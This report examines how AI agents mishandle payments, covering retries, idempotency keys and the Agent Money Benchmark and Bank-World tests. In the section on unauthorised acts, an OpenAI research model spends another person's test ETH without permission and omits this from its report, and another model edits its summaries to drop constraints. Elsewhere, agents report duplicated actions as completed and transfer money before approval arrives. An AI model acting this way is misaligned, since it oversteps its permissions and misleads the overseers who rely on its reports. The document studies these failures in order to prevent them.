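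A strict schema accepts only the listed fields, with exactly the right types. Suppose an agent tries to cap a payment but misspells `max_amount` as `max_amont`. A lenient tool may ignore the unknown field and pay without a cap, whereas a strict one rejects the call.

In *Numeric parameters inside nested arrays coerced to boolean*, another BoltAI user asked for an invoice for one item, and the accounting tool received the quantity as a boolean instead of the number 1. The tool rejected it. A simple Python check for whole numbers could have accepted the boolean, because Python treats `True` as a kind of integer equal to 1. The total would still have been right because the quantity happened to be 1, but if the client had also turned a quantity of 3 into `True`, the invoice would have charged for only one item.

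The payment tool has to check values itself, because the client can change them after the model has written them. Skyfire found that very strict checks can make a tool useless to clients with known faults. Explicit parsing is a reasonable compromise for flags, because the text "false" has only one sensible meaning. For amounts, the tool should return an error that names the field and the expected format. If the model then changes the amount, the tool should generate a new preview.

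A contract test checks that two programs interpret a message the same way. For the confirmation flag, a developer could send `false`, "false", "null" and no value through every supported client, and check that none of them produces a signature. Tests written only in Python could pass `False` directly and miss the faulty conversion. Yin acknowledges a related weakness in the service's own tests of the confirmation step, which used inputs the developer chose instead of real traffic.

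Contract tests can also check whether a tool behaves as its documentation says. On an exchange's test system, a developer could submit a replacement order that the exchange is sure to reject, then check whether the old order is still there. The test needs to be repeated because the exchange may change its software without updating the documentation. Jin and colleagues also recommend testing repeated authorisations, connection timeouts and failed settlements before release.

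Even a call that passes all these checks can contain contradictory amounts. Zellic's *ABI-encoded inputs can mismatch specified amount*, part of a security audit of the trading protocol STFX, describes a function that received an amount in one field and encoded trading instructions in another. The instructions contained their own amount, and nothing checked that the two matched. If the first field contained 100 and the instructions contained 1,000, the protocol would record a trade of 100 while the exchange attempted one of 1,000. Zellic recommended taking the amount from the instructions, and STFX fixed the problem.

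Another model can check for values that have the right type but make no sense. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for tool calls, uses a model to check whether arguments match their descriptions and fall within a reasonable range. Its prompt tells the model to accept an argument when uncertain. That does little harm in a simulation, but a tool that handles real money should stop and ask instead.

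A schema also can't show who made a decision. It can require `confirm` to be a boolean, but a model can write `true` without asking the owner. The tool should therefore compare the payment with the harness's stored record of the owner's approval before signing.

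## Uncertain outcomes and repeated payments

An agent can send a correct payment request and still not know whether the money moved. Suppose it tries to send $50 and the request times out, meaning that no reply arrives within the time limit. The request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through and its reply been lost, or the request may still be in a queue and go through a minute later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, but paying again is right only if the first request never arrived.

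A false failure is a report that a payment failed when it has gone through or is about to, and the agent may then pay twice. A false success is a report that a payment went through when it didn't, and the agent may then mark a bill as paid while the supplier waits for the money.

Yin saw both false successes and false failures in the wallet service. In the false successes, a computer on the payment network returned a transaction number for a payment that never reached the rest of the network. In the false failures, the payment tool stopped looking for the transaction too early.

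### A purchase made twice

One of Yin's scheduled agents bought 200 USDT worth of bitcoin every day. On 30 April 2026, its payment tool reported that the purchase had failed. The agent tried again, but both purchases went through, three minutes apart, so the user spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

The user received bitcoin for both payments and could sell the extra, so the loss may have been limited to fees and any fall in the price. If an agent pays the rent twice, however, the user has to ask the landlord for the money back.

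Yin had already changed the payment tool after an earlier near miss. The change didn't help, because the agent that planned the purchases still treated the tool's first response as final.

The retry was dangerous because the agent called the tool again, and the tool signed a second transaction with a new number. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and executes only one per number, so resending the original signed transaction could not have bought the bitcoin twice.

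### A message delivered twice

The next day, an outside service sent one of Yin's agents a webhook, an automatic message from one web service to another. It started a run to rebalance a portfolio, which means trading until each holding is back at its planned share. The agent's server began the run, but a proxy server, which relays messages, returned an error to the outside service. Eight seconds later, the service resent the same message.

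No payment had failed, and neither the model nor the payment tool had made a mistake. But a server that treats the second message as new will start a second round of trades. If it rejects the message because a run is already in progress, the sender's log will show a failure for a run that is working normally.

### Why one remedy is not enough

Yin traces repeated payments to the tool's report, the agent's decision to retry, and the channel that delivers requests. Fixing one of these does not prevent repeated payments caused by the other two.

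A payment tool should never report "failed" just because it hasn't found the payment. Yin's tool looks for each transaction on the ledger for up to 12 seconds after sending it. If the transaction doesn't appear, the tool reports "uncertain" and includes a link where the user can look it up. This avoids a false report of failure, which could prompt the agent to retry a payment that had gone through. The tool also avoids false reports of success by reporting a payment as sent only after finding it.

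A model can still call the tool again after receiving an "uncertain" result. Yin therefore requires the agent to check the ledger directly and confirm that the first payment is absent before it sends another. On 30 April, this check should have found the first purchase and stopped the second.

Neither rule catches a repeated webhook, because the second message starts a new task with no failed payment to check. The server has to recognise the repeated message. Yin's server calculates a short fingerprint from the sender's identity and the exact bytes of the message, then stores it with the response for 30 seconds. If the same message arrives in that time, the server returns the stored response and does not start a new task. Such a receiver is idempotent, meaning that a request has the same effect whether it arrives once or several times.

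The receiver wouldn't have prevented the double purchase, because the second request came from the agent, not from outside. It also keeps each fingerprint for only 30 seconds, so if the sender retries after 45 seconds, the server starts a second run. Yin's proof that a confirmed payment happens at most once doesn't cover this case, because the proof treats the late retry as a new request.

A longer window catches more late repeats but also blocks some genuine requests. If a user's program sends "buy 50 USDT of bitcoin" twice within the window because the user wants 100 USDT worth, the server makes one purchase and confirms it twice. The fingerprint also changes if the sender adds a new timestamp to each attempt. It is better for the sender to give every event its own identifier and reuse it on each attempt. The server can then store identifiers for days without mistaking separate orders for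 repeats.

### Blind retry and verify-then-retry

A hypothetical example shows why the check is useful. An agent makes 1,000 payments of $50, and all of them go through, but the network loses five of the confirmations (0.5%). Another five attempts time out before any money moves. The agent therefore gets ten identical timeouts, five of which are for bills it has already paid.

| What the agent does after a timeout | Bills paid twice | Bills left unpaid |
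|---|---|---|
| Always retries | 5 ($250) | 0 |
| Never retries | 0 | 5 ($250) |
| Verifies, then retries | 0 | 0 |
| Verifies, then retries, but one payment is still in flight | 1 ($50) | 0 |

The table covers only cases where every retry gets a confirmation, but lost confirmations tend to occur in clusters. If payments go through but no confirmations come back for ten minutes, an agent that retries once a minute could pay the same bill ten times.

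In the last row, the agent checks while the original payment is still in transit. It finds no payment, sends another, and both arrive.

### When the check finds nothing

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that handled billing, email, social media posts and other tasks. Li made some requests time out and recorded every action that took effect. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. When the action was still pending and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models repeated it in 56% of episodes.

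Most of these actions were not payments. The simulated billing service also offered a safeguard against repeated charges, so the 56% is a better guide to a plain ledger transfer than to a card payment.

Li proves that even a more careful model can't solve this problem by checking alone. If the original request is lost, an agent that always completes the task within a time *T* must send a second request before *T*. Now suppose the original is only delayed and takes effect later than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time new actions take to show up in a search. When the agent decides, it has seen exactly the same evidence as if the original were lost, so it sends the second request and both take effect.

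For example, suppose an agent always decides within five minutes whether a payment has gone through, using a search that runs two minutes behind. If the original payment goes through after eight minutes, the agent will have found no record of it and will pay twice.

The agent can avoid repeating a payment by waiting before it checks, provided it knows the longest time a request can stay in flight. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking completed 99% of tasks without a repeat. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, even software that waited an hour completed only 84% of tasks without a repeat, and the average task took almost 50 simulated minutes. Some payments carry an expiry time after which the payment system rejects them, so an agent that finds no payment after that time knows it won't appear later.

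*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* describes the same kind of delay in x402 payments. The facilitator, the service that submits the payment, may stop waiting before the ledger confirms it and report a failed settlement, although the payment is confirmed soon afterwards. The seller then has the money, but the facilitator has no record of it. A buyer's agent that signs a new payment at this point could pay twice. Resending the original signed authorisation is safer for the buyer, because the ledger settles each authorisation only once.

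Software around the model can make repeated payments more likely, because many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model sees any error. In Li's tests, this reduced the share of tasks completed without a repeat from 72% to 50%. A developer who has told the agent to check before retrying also has to switch off automatic retries for any payment that lacks protection against repeats.

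Another piece of software checked for the original action before letting an identical request through, and the model was told about the check. Like the model, the software couldn't detect requests still in flight. For one model, gpt-6-sol, late requests led to repeats in 71% of episodes with this software, up from 50% without it. The model asked a human operator for help in only 3% of these episodes when told about the check, down from 12%.

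The instructions also affected how often agents repeated an action. Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it, repeats rose from 12% to 22% where a check could have revealed the original, and from 58% to 71% where the request was still being processed. Owners who leave out such a sentence should expect the higher rates.

The agent is also unlikely to tell its owner that it repeated an action. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a repeated action.

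### Idempotency keys

Payment providers can prevent duplicate payments even when the original request is still in progress. The payer's software attaches an idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended payment, and uses the same key each time it sends the request. The provider then carries out the payment at most once.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the client creates a key and Stripe saves the result of the first request that carries it, then returns that result for any later request with the same key. If an agent's software charges $50 with the key "order-1042" and the reply gets lost, the software can send the request again with the same key. Stripe then returns the original confirmation and doesn't charge the card again. *API idempotency*, from the payment company Adyen, also advises resending a request with the same key after a timeout.

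Stripe also saves errors, including the general server error 500, so repeating the request with the same key returns the same error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns against switching to a new key, because a request that returned a 500 error may still have had an effect. The client should first find out what happened to the original request.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the possible responses to a timeout when a search has found nothing. Applied to a payment, their analysis gives the number of times the payee receives the money:

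| Response | Original never executed | Original still in flight | Original executed but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the same key results in one payment in every column. A key added only on the retry is no better than a new one, since the original request didn't include it. The protection also ends when the provider deletes its record of the key, so an agent that resumes a task after several days has to look up the payment before trying again.

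To measure how much idempotency keys help, Li reran four models with a key option on every service and changed nothing else. Repeats after a late request fell from 61% to 9%. The remaining repeats came from how the models handled the keys.

### When a model creates the key

In Li's tests with late requests, agents that reused the original key never caused a repeat in 432 attempts. In another 56 attempts, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of these led to a repeat. Twice, an agent made up a new key for its second attempt, in at least one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both attempts repeated the action. The provider treats a request with a new key as a different payment, even if the key resembles the original.

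A model can also pick the wrong key from its context. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out request, its valid key and, in some cases, a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, chose the second key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

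These were software tasks such as opening a bug report, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. The result still matters for a payment agent, whose context may contain the keys of many earlier payments.

A session reset can remove the key. Suppose an agent creates its own key for a $380 order, the request times out, and the session crashes. In the new session, the agent finds the order in its notes but not the key, so it creates another key, and the provider accepts a second payment of $380.

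Code can avoid this by calculating the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the formula

k = hash(agent, type of action, payload, time bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period the request falls in, such as a particular hour. The hash function turns these into a short identifier, the key. The same inputs always give the same key, so a new session can recreate it.

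With one-hour time buckets, software that recalculates the key for each attempt produces different keys at 9:59 and 10:01, and the payment can go through twice. Two separate orders for the same item in the same bucket get the same key, and the provider ignores the second. If the model writes part of the payload, changing a note from "beans" to "coffee beans" also changes the key.

It is safer for the harness to create one key per order or invoice and save it to disk before the first attempt. After a reset, it finds the key by looking up the invoice number, so the model never has to remember or copy the key. This doesn't prevent a second payment if a seller sends a new bill for something the agent has already bought, as some sellers in *Agent Money Benchmark* do, because the new bill gets a new key.

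### Paying before or after delivery

A purchase can also go wrong when the payment and the delivery don't match. Jin and colleagues found nine payment-settlement issues on GitHub, including failures that affected sellers and buyers. In Bindu, sellers could do work without being paid. In another project, the buyer had authorised an x402 payment correctly, but the seller's server refused it during verification and delivered nothing.

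After a refused payment, as after a timeout, the buyer's agent has to decide whether to try again. The money has probably not moved, because verification normally comes before settlement. But the seller still has a signed authorisation, so the agent should make sure it has expired or can no longer settle before signing another.

Bindu's fix was to settle the payment before doing the work. *SoK* (2026), a study of payment systems for agents, tested this order and found that it prevents unpaid work. However, a buyer can pay and not receive the service, and the retry in those tests did not restore it.

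*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* reproduced both problems. In a form of x402 that settles several payments together, the server checked the buyer's signed voucher and delivered the service, but the seller's later claim failed because it exceeded the buyer's balance. In another protocol, MPP, the server accepted a payment over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments, and then returned an error instead of the product.

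An agent that receives such an error has paid but has not received the product. If it starts the purchase again, it pays twice for one product. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* tested a remedy in which the server records, as soon as it accepts the payment, that the buyer is entitled to the product. The buyer can then ask for delivery again, or for compensation, without authorising another payment. This remedy depends on the seller's software, so the buyer's agent should also save proof of each payment before it waits for the delivery.

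### The price of caution

Yin's record of scheduled purchases covers 87 runs of the kind of agent that made the double purchase, and it suggests how often a cautious agent stops.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28 | 32% |
| Escalation: the agent asked a person instead of repeating a payment | 28 | 32% |
| Error: the payment tool failed and the agent did not retry | 21 | 24% |
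| Abort: a safety rule stopped the run | 10 | 11% |

None of the 87 runs produced a duplicate payment, but fewer than a third succeeded. If every run was supposed to spend 200 USDT, the successful ones spent 5,600 of the planned 17,400 USDT.

The record has no comparison group, so it can't show how many duplicates the rules prevented. The period it covers is also unclear. Yin says the figures cover the agents' whole lifetime, yet doesn't count the double purchase among the 87 runs and says it came before the verify-then-retry rule.

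Some of the 21 errors may have been real failures that a retry wouldn't have fixed, rather than results of caution. If the first payment had already gone through, stopping the second was correct even though the user had asked for the purchase. The share of blocked runs therefore doesn't give a minimum for how often the safety rules stop a legitimate payment, although Yin argues that it does because no attacker was involved.

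Missing a daily bitcoin purchase does little harm, since the user can make it up the next day. A missed loan repayment could lead to a penalty, and escalating the problem to a person helps only if that person answers in time. Software could settle some of these cases on its own by waiting until the original payment has expired and then checking the ledger again.

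## How often current models make payment errors in tests

Two tests from 2026 measure how often current models mishandle money. In the Agent Money Benchmark, agents buy data for a few cents at a time. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed at least 78 of the benchmark's 80 payment tasks. In Bank-World, where agents do the work of bank employees, the same three models each succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts.

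### Buying data from unreliable sellers

Chen and colleagues ran each of 12 models once on each of the 80 payment tasks, for 960 runs in all. In each task, a client asks a question, sets a budget and requires an expense report. The agent chooses among simulated sellers and pays them in real USDC. Before it pays, it can compare a quote with the seller's listed price, check whether the quote has expired and review its earlier purchases.

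In 27 of the tasks, the main difficulty is calculation and accounting, and in another 27 it is getting the data within the budget. The other 26 are adversarial tasks, in which sellers may charge more than their listed price, ask for a second payment for the same item, deliver the wrong data or imitate another seller.

Software grades each run by comparing the charges on the ledger with the quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report. A run has a money error if it contains at least one payment or budget error, whatever the amount.

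The agents failed 175 runs (18.2%). Of these, 119 (12.4% of all runs) contained a money error. The table gives the main reason for each failure.

| Main reason for failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 55 |
| Payment above the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Wrong or untraceable data, or a failed delivery reported as received | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
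| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Run not finished | 8 |

Agents accepted 60 of the 343 quotes that were above the listed price (17.5%). When asked to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases (48.1%). Agents could see the listed prices and their own receipts, so a lookup would have revealed either attempt to overcharge them.

In one published example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a sheet of company data. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001, and its run failed because of the duplicate payment, even though it spent less in total than Opus ($0.013 compared with $0.022).

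The money-error rate therefore measures how often an agent loses control of its payments, not how much money it loses. The duplicate payment here cost a tenth of a cent, but the same error could make an agent pay a $1,000 invoice twice. Sonnet paid again on all nine such requests it received, and Opus on none.

The next table shows the three best models, the two weakest and the two from the example.

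| Model | Calculation (of 27) | Budget (of 27) | Adversarial (of 26) | All tasks (of 80) | Tasks with a money error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 27 | 25 | 79 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 79 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 27 | 26 | 79 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 27 | 25 | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 27 | 7 | 58 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 | 23 | 9 | 49 | 28 |
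| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 2 | 36 | 26 |

Across all 12 models, agents passed 93.8% of budget runs, 85.2% of calculation runs and 65.7% of adversarial runs. Sonnet passed every budget task but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, so an owner shouldn't rely on one kind of test.

The adversarial tasks produced 107 of the 175 failures. The other 68 came from 648 runs, a rate of 10.5%. This is a better estimate of how often agents fail when nobody is trying to cheat them, but it is still rough, because a task can mix all three difficulties and many of the failures were wrong answers rather than wrong payments.

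The authors work for BlockRun, which also runs the service through which the test reached the models.

### What 79 out of 80 means for thousands of payments

A score of 79 out of 80 is 98.75%, but a model could get it by luck if its true success rate were somewhat lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 79 out of 80, it runs from 93.3% to 99.8%. The table shows what rates in this range would mean for an agent that kept doing similar tasks, if each task's outcome were independent of the others.

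| True success rate | Expected failures in 1,000 tasks | Chance of 100 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 93.3% | 67 | 0.1% |
| 98.75% | 12 or 13 | 28% |
| 99.8% | 2 | 82% |

Not all of these failures would be wrong payments. The three best models made no money errors, but 80 tasks are too few to show that they never would. If a model makes no such errors in n tasks, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 80 tasks, that limit is 3.75%. A model would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a money error to show that its rate is below one in 10,000.

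The rate for a single payment should be lower, because a task can include several payments. If the average task had five, the 80 tasks would include 400 payments, and the limit would fall to 0.75%. The average x402 buyer on Base made about 689 payments in a month, so an agent with a 0.75% error rate would get about five wrong.

Real purchases may be easier than these, since most sellers don't set traps. But these three models scored highest of the 12 tested, and the top scores in any test partly reflect luck. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the results can't show whether it would pass the same task again.

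### Doing a bank employee's work

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. Half of the tasks give the agent a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated manager supplies information, approves requests and changes instructions during the task.

The agent has to find the relevant records, work out the amounts, get any approval needed, post the transactions and write to the people concerned. It must do all of this correctly to get a full pass.

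| Model | Full passes (of 400 attempts) | Tasks passed at least once (of 50) | Tasks passed all eight times (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 195 (48.8%) | 34 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 172 (43.0%) | 35 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 (37.5%) | 38 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 141 (35.3%) | 42 | 1 |

Grok passed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it passed only one task on every attempt. An owner who tested it once on each task would have seen some successes that it couldn't reliably repeat.

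These figures overstate the number of payment errors. In one task, 31 of the 32 attempts dropped a fact from an existing review note, so they couldn't fully pass even if the payments were correct. Of the 574 single-assignment attempts that reached the right main decision, 173 left required actions undone. Failing to make a payment can harm a customer, but it's a different problem from making an unintended one.

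The grading also has weaknesses. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the parts that software couldn't check, including those in its own attempts, though Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the same attempts and agreed on about 98% of the full-pass results. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also means others can't rerun the test without his help.

### Fetching, calculating and executing once

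To pay correctly, an agent must fetch the facts, calculate the amount and make the payment once. The two tests include failures at each step.

Sometimes the agent never looked up a fact it needed. In one Bank-World task, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the amount needed to pay off a loan using the 7.40% interest rate on the bank's screen. A later agreement had lowered the rate to 6.90%, but the agent never opened that document.

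In another task, the agents had all the facts they needed but still paid some people too much. Three partners, Ava, Ben and Cora, were dividing assets in shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The assets were $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities that the partners had already received, and a $275 receivable (money still owed by someone) that belonged to Ava.

The receivable isn't cash, so the agent can't pay it out, but it counts towards the total of $59,275. Each partner should receive a share of that total, minus what they already have. For Ava, this is

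0.40 × $59,275 − $7,000 − $275 = $16,435

Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven. Their payments match a calculation that leaves out the receivable and divides only $59,000.

| Partner | Securities already received | Correct cash payment | Payment without the receivable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | $7,000 | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 | +$165.00 |
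| Ben | $7,200 | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 | −$96.25 |
| Cora | $4,800 | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 | −$68.75 |
| Total | $19,000 | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 | $0.00 |

Both sets of payments add up to $40,000, so comparing the account balance with the payment records would not reveal the mistake. Opus and Sol divided the money correctly every time.

All four models made a similar omission when they had to pay suppliers from a $40,000 credit facility. The borrower had already drawn $11,313.78, and other commitments took up $21,000, which left $7,686.22. In 31 of 32 attempts, the agents ordered payments of $19,000, the amount left if one ignores the money already drawn. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read the drawn amount in the loan record but didn't subtract it.

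Agents can also calculate correctly but post the transactions incorrectly. One task involved refunds on which the bank charged fees of $137.80 and $206.40. An agent could deduct the fees from the refunds, or pay the full refunds and charge the fees separately. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees and also charged them separately. In 23 of these, the customer received $344.20 too little, the sum of the two fees. The repeated payments to sellers in the Agent Money Benchmark are also posting errors, because the agent already had the receipt.

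A payment can be correct and made only once but still lack the required approval. Rupawalla audited nine tasks for this problem. In 255 attempts, agents carried out payments or fee waivers that required approval, and in 41 of those attempts, no earlier approval matched the action. In one case, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 but found evidence for a higher figure. It requested approval for $51,800, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the money anyway. The manager approved the request about three minutes later.

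Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, had already found that unreliable handling of whole tasks limited agents more than poor mathematics did. The errors with the receivable and the credit facility fit that finding, since each sum is easy once the agent includes every item.

### What the tests leave out

Neither test covers the technical faults that caused several of the failures described so far.

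| Condition | Agent Money Benchmark | Bank-World |
|---|---|---|
| Session crash or reset | Not included | Not included |
| Compaction | Not included | Not included, but planned as future work |
| Units that differ between model and payment tool | Not included | Not included |
| Lost reply after a payment | Not included | Not included |
| Repeated request for payment | Included | Not included |
| Instructions that change during a task | Not included | Included |
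| Several attempts at each task | No | Yes, eight |

The Agent Money Benchmark requires some unit conversion. In the published example, the client gives share counts in thousands and wants the answer in millions of dollars. But the instructions state both units, and a mistake would make the answer wrong without changing any payment. An agent could therefore pass every such task and still enter 25 where a tool requires 25,000,000.

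The test also includes sellers who take the money and fail to deliver. In these cases the agent knows that its payment went through, unlike when a reply is lost.

A model's score in either test therefore does not show how it would behave after a crash or a compaction. In the compaction experiments, models that always obeyed a rule while it was in their context often broke it after a summary left it out.

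### Would better models be enough?

Three models scored 79 out of 80. To conclude from this that payment errors will disappear as models improve would assume that stronger models make fewer payment errors, that these models' test results carry over to other work, that owners will use them, and that the errors come from the model's own choices.

Claude Fable 5.1 made errors with money in 5% of the payment tasks, while its successor, Fable 5.2, made none. GPT-6 Luna passed 2 of the 26 adversarial tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed all 26. Every model used the same software and dealt with the same sellers, so the differences in results come largely from the models and their settings.

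The second claim has less support. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98.8% of the payment tasks but only 37.5% of its Bank-World attempts. Part of the gap is due to Bank-World's stricter standard. But Gemini also divided the $40,000 wrongly all eight times, although the arithmetic was no harder than in many of the purchasing tasks. Later models may well avoid that mistake, but their owners would still need to test them on the kind of payments the models will make.

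Cost is a reason to doubt the third. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $1.43 per payment task, mostly for running the model, while Luna cost about $0.07. Few owners will spend over a dollar to supervise purchases worth two cents. GPT-6.1 Sol made no money errors and cost less than Fable 5.2, at about $0.26 per task, but that was still nearly four times Luna's cost. An owner who chooses by price alone will get Luna, which made 26 money errors.

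The fourth claim is false for many of the failures in earlier sections. Yin lists six faults that payment software must withstand, and three of them begin outside the model. The balance can change after the agent plans a payment, the payment's outcome can be unclear, and the same request can arrive twice.

A stronger model can sometimes compensate, for example by checking the ledger before it repeats a payment. But in Li's tests, even the strongest models often repeated an action while the original was still pending, because no check could find it yet.

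The model has no chance to respond to other faults. In Yin's wallet service, the model correctly asked for a preview, but other software converted the value `false` to text, which the tool treated as permission to pay. When Lobstar Wilde crashed, the provider was rejecting its requests before they reached the model.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overspent on running the model itself. If the software doesn't cap total spending, a loop of failed attempts that cost a few cents each can run up a bill of thousands of dollars. These incidents involved computing bills rather than payments to other people, but a payment tool without a cap would have the same weakness. The catalogue doesn't show how common such incidents are.

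Better models might help here indirectly, because they also write and review the software. But at Moonwell, two AI reviewers and the human reviewers all overlooked a missing multiplication. More capable reviewers may catch more of these errors, but someone still has to install the corrected software before it protects anyone.

Yin argues that if all the checks in the wallet service work, an unintended payment can happen only if the agent chooses the wrong payment. Avoiding that error depends mostly on the model. In Yin's test of 60 difficult requests, the checks raised one cautious model's score by only about three percentage points, because it already declined most risky actions without them.

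The partner distribution is an example of such a fault. Even if each payment had a valid signature, a sufficient balance and an exact preview, and went out only once, Ava would still get $165 too much. To prevent that, the model or a person has to notice that the $275 is missing.

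## Sorting the failures into kinds

People classify failures to find what caused a mistaken payment, choose a repair, count incidents or decide who is responsible. One scheme rarely serves all four purposes, as the double purchase in Yin's wallet service illustrates.

The trouble began when the payment tool wrongly reported a failure, but the lasting fix was made in the agent that plans purchases. The incident involved one unintended payment but two faults, the false report and the hasty retry. To decide who should bear the loss, a court or an insurer would also want to know who ran the service and what they had promised the user, which a list of software faults doesn't include.

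### Error, attack and unauthorised act

An investigator first has to determine whether the payment was an error, an attack or an unauthorised act. In an error, the agent is doing its job with money it is allowed to use, but makes the payment incorrectly. In an attack, somebody else causes the payment for their own benefit. In an unauthorised act, the agent makes the payment it planned to make, but without permission.

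In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrencies on X, and queued instructions to send money. The agent transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. On the ledger, this attack looks much like Lobstar Wilde's gift, because both were large transfers to a stranger with a valid signature. But Lobstar Wilde needed a correct figure for its own purchase, whereas aixbt sent the amount it was instructed to send, so its owner needed better security on the control panel.

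In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an unauthorised act by an internal research model. On 26 June, the model had been updating a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. This required a fee in test tokens, which have no value outside testing. OpenAI wrote in its report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, that it "supplied no funded wallet" and gave no permission to spend from an account the model found by itself. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model tried and failed to get free test tokens, then found somebody else's account and paid the fee from it.

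The model considered whether it had permission. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), its reasoning log shows that it judged the spending acceptable, partly because the tokens had no real-world value. OpenAI concludes in its report that a model may go ahead without the account holder's consent if it expects to do little harm.

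None of the faults from earlier sections contributed. The model had looked up the balance, and nothing in the published reports suggests that it paid the wrong fee or paid twice. The people who set the task got the working code they asked for. The small cost fell on an account holder who had nothing to do with the task.

The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs. Engadget writes that the model hid the act, but quotes OpenAI as saying only that it "did not disclose" what it had done. An omission is weak evidence of concealment, because models also tend to leave out accidental mistakes. In Li's tests of late requests and lost replies, models that accidentally repeated an action usually reported the task as completed.

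OpenAI responded by keeping models off the live internet in similar tests and alerting security staff if a model goes online without permission. A better balance check would not have prevented this failure.

A spending rule can go missing through either an error or an unauthorised act. In the compaction experiments, rules disappeared because a model shortened a conversation badly. But ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that edited the summaries it worked from to "disregard its normal constraints".

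Suppose the café agent pays $380 for coffee beans, and the owner's $200 limit is missing from its context. The payment and the final summary would look the same whether the limit had dropped out by accident or the model had removed it on purpose. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need the model's reasoning log or many summaries to compare. Pinning would restore the limit in both cases, but a model that had removed it on purpose might still ignore it.

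### Nine classes from one wallet service

Yin recorded nine classes of failure while building the wallet service. Earlier sections mention most of them. The table shows where each one arises, judging by Yin's descriptions, and which check is meant to catch it.

| Class | Where it arises | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Phantom success: a transaction number for a payment that never spreads through the network | Network computer | Report success only after finding the payment |
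| 2. Phantom failure: the payment goes through after the tool has stopped looking | Payment tool | Report "uncertain" |
| 3. Preview bypass: the text "false" counts as true | Between the client program and the payment tool | Require confirmation of a preview |
| 4. Wrong wallet: the chosen wallet is empty | Choice of wallet | Check that the payment is possible before signing |
| 5. Provider gap: no single service covers the route | Outside services | None |
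| 6. Indexer lag: the database is behind the ledger | Indexer | Check that the payment is possible before signing |
| 7. Stale context: the agent repeats an outdated conclusion | Model's context | Look up the current state again |
| 8. Half-finished "atomic" command | Exchange | Check that the payment is possible before signing |
| 9. Duplicate webhook: one message arrives twice | Delivery channel | Recognise the repeated message |

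Classes 4, 6 and 8 have different origins, but the same check applies to all three. Developers should keep them separate when looking for the cause of a failure, but can treat them as one task when deciding what to build next.

The cause of a failure is sometimes debatable. Yin attributes class 8 to the exchange's interface in the paper's introduction, but to the language model in a later passage. Either answer is reasonable, because the exchange did not behave as documented and the agent relied on the documentation.

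The paper's incident table has nine rows, but its caption mentions eight classes. The webhook class was probably added late. Yin's test suite has 60 prompts, seven or eight for each of eight classes, and a separate test covers webhooks.

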